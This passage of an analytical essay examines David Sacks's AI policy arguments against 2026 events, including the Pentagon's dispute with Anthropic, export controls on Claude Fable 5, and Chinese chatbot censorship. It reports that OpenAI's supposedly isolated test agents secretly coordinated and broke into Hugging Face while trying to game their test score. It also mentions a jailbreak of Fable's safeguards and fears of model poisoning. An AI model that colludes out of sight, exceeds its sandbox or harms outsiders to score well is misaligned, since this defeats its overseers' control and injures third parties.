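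The money has helped to build a large network of think tanks and campaign groups, but Sacks needs to show that it changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is older than most of the campaigning. A survey by the polling company Ipsos, published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, asked a similar question and found 78% in China and 35% in the United States. The American share therefore rose slightly during the years when, by Sacks's account, propaganda was turning the country against AI.

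Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objected that Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In* use "doomer" for people with either kind of worry. He also pointed out that in a 2025 episode attacking doomers, the hosts repeatedly called existential risk real but said it had not yet arrived. If so, they disagree with the doomers about timing and remedies, and can't easily treat the fear itself as something donors invented.

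Critics have questioned Sacks's motives too. On 30 November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he had kept hundreds of technology investments, many in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. Sacks replied on *All-In* that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that public service had cost him money (transcribed in StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?*, 2025). Even if he made those sales, he could still gain from the investments he kept. His forecasts can be tested without settling the question of his motives.

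### How the forecasts have held up

Sacks was largely right about competition. By September 2026, the top companies were releasing new models about every two weeks, while open-source models competed mainly on price, according to *GPT-6 Hits AGI?* (2026), Shortform's summary of an *All-In* episode. No developer has used AI self-improvement to pull far ahead of its competitors.

But the top of the market has narrowed. In September 2026 Sacks himself described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, less than a year after he had counted five major competitors. Close competition also doesn't make AI safe. If one company's model becomes dangerous, its rivals may soon have models with similar abilities, and a company with rivals close behind has less time for testing.

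His claims about human direction have held up less well. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Early in 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, almost two working days. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cautioned that the score was very noisy but put the doubling time at three to four months at most, which means at least an eightfold increase in a year. Sacks's picture of a person who prompts, checks and prompts again no longer fits tasks this long. He still has a point about checking, since a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon.

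Longer time horizons also matter for automated AI research. A model that can sometimes finish a day or two of software work can take over some of the coding behind AI experiments. It falls short of the self-directed researcher that Sacks said would require AGI, but it may be enough to start the gradual loop that his argument overlooks.

The most serious evidence against Sacks's case is an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest runs were still on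 hold in mid-August.

On *All-In* that September, the hosts blamed the attack on basic security failures and mocked the more lurid accounts of it, according to Shortform. They were right that swarms of agents taking notes are normal in such systems and no sign of sentience. But bad security explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked another company without being asked.

Sacks could correctly say that his claim about objectives survives, because people gave the agents their original task. But this offers little comfort, because the agents chose their own means, including a crime against an outsider. They were misaligned in the ordinary sense, pursuing goals their makers and users did not intend, and this required neither free will nor a final purpose of their own. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that in hundreds of thousands of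 messages the agents never asked their developers whether they wanted any of this. The incident was still far from a takeover, since the agents were pursuing a test score and OpenAI kept the power to stop training.

### "Becoming a panic"

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Public alarm was already high after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with his own warning. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

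"I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, partly agreed, calling the previous ten days of debate absurd and irresponsible but considering anxiety about AI rational. One break-in does not establish Amodei's six-month forecast, but the break-in did happen.

Sacks argued that developers must make their own products safe. He wrote on X that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought superintelligence was too dangerous, they could agree not to build it, and that this did not require suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted to discipline developers through product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, rather than through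 an approval process.

Sacks is plainly right about responsibility, since OpenAI designed the July test and could have contained it better without anyone's permission. His advice on slowing down is less convincing. A company that pauses alone loses ground to the rivals whose vigour he praises, and antitrust law exists to examine agreements between competitors to hold back a product. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. The companies could still do a great deal of safety work separately, and Altman said that this work need not wait for a waiver.

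Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and it can work after an accident like July's. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. But courts act after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A disaster costing that much would already bankrupt the company, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent one costing ten times more. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that worry the people Sacks calls doomers, and it is enough only if those catastrophes are as unlikely as he thinks.

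It also fits awkwardly with his complaint about Colorado, where he objected to making toolmakers liable for how customers used their tools. He can distinguish a defective product from a customer's misuse, but a developer that fears lawsuits over harmful answers has the same motive to filter them under a product liability law as under a discrimination law.

Sacks moved towards his opponents on one point. He told Bloomberg that the country should have some standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He had already questioned whether METR met that condition. A year earlier, he had treated California's transparency law as a stepping stone to federal control. He was now willing to accept some transparency rules, but still rejected government approval of new models.

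## 2026: government pressure on AI companies under Trump

In late May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI that called for political involvement "capable of slowing things down". Sacks replied on X by asking what would stop governments from using sweeping power over AI, if granted in the name of safety, to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that he called this "the real alignment problem", a term that usually refers to the difficulty of making AI do what people intend.

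Sacks's question applies to any government, including the one he advised. The Trump administration had by then blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to lift limits on surveillance and weapons. Less than three weeks later, the administration forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Sacks had already accused the company of regulatory capture. He was still AI czar when the first dispute broke out, and he was co-chair of the president's science council during the second.

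### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, who has since left the White House, gave the following account on the podcast EconTalk (2026). The Biden administration accepted a contract that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find, track and kill a target without human involvement. Trump's Pentagon expanded the deal in the summer of 2025 and kept both bans. That autumn Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI, decided that the military could not accept the bans and asked for "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

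According to Zeale, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. Ball thinks the law leaves a large gap. Weather apps and other services sell data on where people's phones go, and agencies can buy it without this legally counting as "surveillance". The time it takes to analyse the data has protected most people. If an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's life, covering a million people would take 4,000 analysts about a year. A language model could do much of that work instead.

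On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for companies from hostile countries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Dario Amodei refused. The Pentagon had offered new contract language, but the company said it contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026)).

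More than an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. According to Ball, the formal designation in March was narrower and covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

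The government has a serious argument that an elected president, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael said on All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026) that a company unwilling to see its product used for military purposes "shouldn't be selling to the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Sacks was absent from that episode. While the military was using Claude in the war on Iran, Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to invent facts or ignore instructions. Nobody can yet inspect a model thoroughly enough to rule that out, so the buyer has to trust the company that made it.

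These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But they don't explain why a contractor should lose its right to use Claude for unrelated civilian work, and they are hard to reconcile with the deal the Pentagon then made with OpenAI. Ball said OpenAI relied on technical safeguards, so that its model could recognize a request for domestic mass surveillance and refuse it. Anthropic had only written limits and no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore riskier if the worry is that a supplier could stop the military in the middle of an operation.

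### Two courts

Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She explained her reasons in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. It rested mainly on the claim that Anthropic could still access Claude after the military had installed it. Government lawyers abandoned that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was about "trust", and they based it partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

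Lin found that the government's conduct did not match its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. Just after the announcement, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which is unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, and that they had denied Anthropic a fair process before penalizing it. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from anyone it likes.

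Challenges under the second law, a 2018 statute on the security of federal purchasing, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). That court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains its technology (MLex, *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

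On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision as well. The courts may therefore find the designation lawful. But a lawful power can still be the kind Sacks warns about, and the president cited Anthropic's politics when he used this one.

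The Anthropic dispute is stronger evidence of government pressure than anything in the social media cases. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties publicly, whereas the plaintiffs in those cases could not tie the removal of their posts to particular officials. Anthropic also alleged that officials had called its customers and urged them to leave, which, if true, is the sort of informal pressure Sacks condemned under Biden. Unlike in his main example, the government wanted to change what the military could do with Claude, not what Claude told the public. The dispute is relevant to the other half of his warning, about surveillance, for which he had given no example. No evidence has emerged that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, but it penalized a company that insisted on a promise not to use its product for that purpose.

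### What Sacks said about the dispute

Two days after Trump's order, while still in office, Sacks drew attention to Anthropic's politics, though he might have been expected to sympathize with a company under government pressure. Responding to an old video in which the investor Marc Andreessen described the Biden administration's plans to centralize AI, he wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over" (MRC Free Speech America (2026)).

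On *All-In* on 27 March, the week he announced that he was stepping down as czar, Sacks defended Michael against a report alleging a conflict of interest over shares in the AI company Perplexity. Benzinga's *David Sacks Slams Anthropic As 'Ruthless' Amid Pentagon Clash* quotes him calling Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty". Lin had just issued a preliminary order blocking the Pentagon's measures, partly because they looked like retaliation.

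Both comments are about who Anthropic's people are and how they behave. Even if he was right about them, a rule against governments punishing companies for their views has to protect ruthless companies with partisan staff, because governments are most likely to punish those companies.

### Export controls and the "voluntary framework"

Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had responded by switching both models off for everyone.

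Sacks defended the action the next day in a post quoted in New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." Sacks called this a "reasonable safety request", said officials had acted "reluctantly", and denied any connection to the earlier dispute.

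Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the government's letter contained no details, and that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Sacks replied that a company which had presented Mythos as a cyberweapon could hardly call a hole in its safeguards trivial. That is a fair point, but a particular jailbreak of a dangerous model can still expose little of the danger.

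His defence is hard to reconcile with his warning in May about powers that governments acquire for safety and later use for other purposes. In June, officials took a leading chatbot away from all its users in an evening, without publishing any standard that it had failed. Stopping a hacking tool is different from controlling opinions, as he could argue, but a future administration could use the same power on a weaker pretext.

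The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only the repair of a security fault, but the phrase could also cover much broader changes to a product that the public uses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said that it undercut global safety.

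Sacks was more consistent about formal rules. Trump postponed an executive order on AI on 21 May, and according to MRC Free Speech America, Politico named Sacks as a leading voice against signing it. In June Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the arrangement works as licensing in practice. Developers may not feel free to decline after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

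Sacks's preference for informal requests over a standing system doesn't necessarily leave the government with less power. Officials who act case by case can be just as coercive, and companies and voters have no written rules to hold them to.

### Ownership and approval

On 5 June Sacks opposed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government a half stake in the large AI companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks blamed AI executives for the bill's appeal, saying they had advertised the technology's risks and neglected its benefits. He warned that state ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He wrote that AI in government hands "won’t just moderate posts; it will curate reality" and could make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour.

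Sacks's post objecting to public ownership of AI companies is the best evidence that his warning is more than partisan. The day before, the news site NOTUS had reported that Trump's officials were discussing public stakes in AI companies, and hours after the post Trump spoke warmly of making the public "a partner with the companies". Sanders wanted the government to be able to block companies' decisions, while the administration's talks centred on shares that companies would give up voluntarily, but Sacks's objection to ownership applied to both plans. However, he predicted in the post that officials would turn AI against conservatives.

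In July, Sacks warned of "woke lobotomized models". On the 7 November episode of *All-In*, after the Democrats' midterm victories, he predicted a federal AI department that would require censorship before approving a model, as China already does.

### How China controls its chatbots

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator has required AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and has banned output that harms "the nation's image". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how companies reportedly comply. A developer prepares 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model answers safely, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can also remove banned subjects from the model's training text and add filters that stop an answer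 as it appears.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

Censored training data may explain why the Chinese models are more restrictive. Ball and Hackemann note that even Western models censor themselves somewhat when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has passed through China's controls. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models were more restrictive in English too, where that explanation is weaker. Although their comparison cannot isolate the effect of one regulation, together with the mandatory refusal lists it is strong evidence that state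 pressure changes models' answers.

The regulator can influence those answers without writing them if it has the power to keep a product off the market and a standard so vague that a developer can't be sure what it forbids. The developer then censors its own product, and refuses too much because a forbidden answer could put it out of business, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a customer. Sacks attributes the same mechanism to the "DEI layer", but the penalty here is much stronger.

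China's case also gives some support to his preferred remedy. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can alter them, which they can't do with a closed model. In February 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had been avoiding, and released the new version for anyone to use.

### The bills in Congress

Sacks's November forecast is half right about the three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in Transformer in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, rather than a separate department, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to his prediction because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials block a dangerous model but would not set binding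 federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The censorship part of the forecast has less support. The bills would give officials power over models on the grounds that they are dangerous, a different test from China's "core values". Sacks can reply that a later official might stretch "dangerous" to cover misinformation or offensive answers. Congress could reduce that risk by forbidding the regulator to consider a model's political viewpoint and by giving developers a quick appeal to a court.

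None of the bills is law. If one passed soon, its regulator would be in the department that shut down Fable and would answer to Trump until January 2029. The events of June 2026 are already evidence of how officials would use the power to block a model. The officials then were Republicans, and Sacks took their side.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that Sacks's post about the Pope "arguably gets the solution exactly backwards". He wrote that unelected private companies can already censor, surveil and control citizens. He added that the government was punishing companies for refusing to let their systems be used for state surveillance, an evident reference to Anthropic.

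Elon Musk's chatbot Grok illustrates Marcus's point about private power. Ball and Hackemann write that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that the chatbot's tone soon shifted. They also say that xAI deliberately realigned Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. On either account, someone inside xAI altered what millions of people could read, without a government request.

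Sacks's best answer is that people can leave a company more easily than a government. Someone who distrusts Grok can open a competitor's chatbot within a minute, whereas a federal rule would bind every American developer at once. But this answer depends on users having competitors to switch to, and by September 2026 Sacks himself was calling the top of the market a duopoly. Switching also becomes harder as chatbots turn into the personal assistants he expects, which will hold years of users' messages, plans and medical questions.
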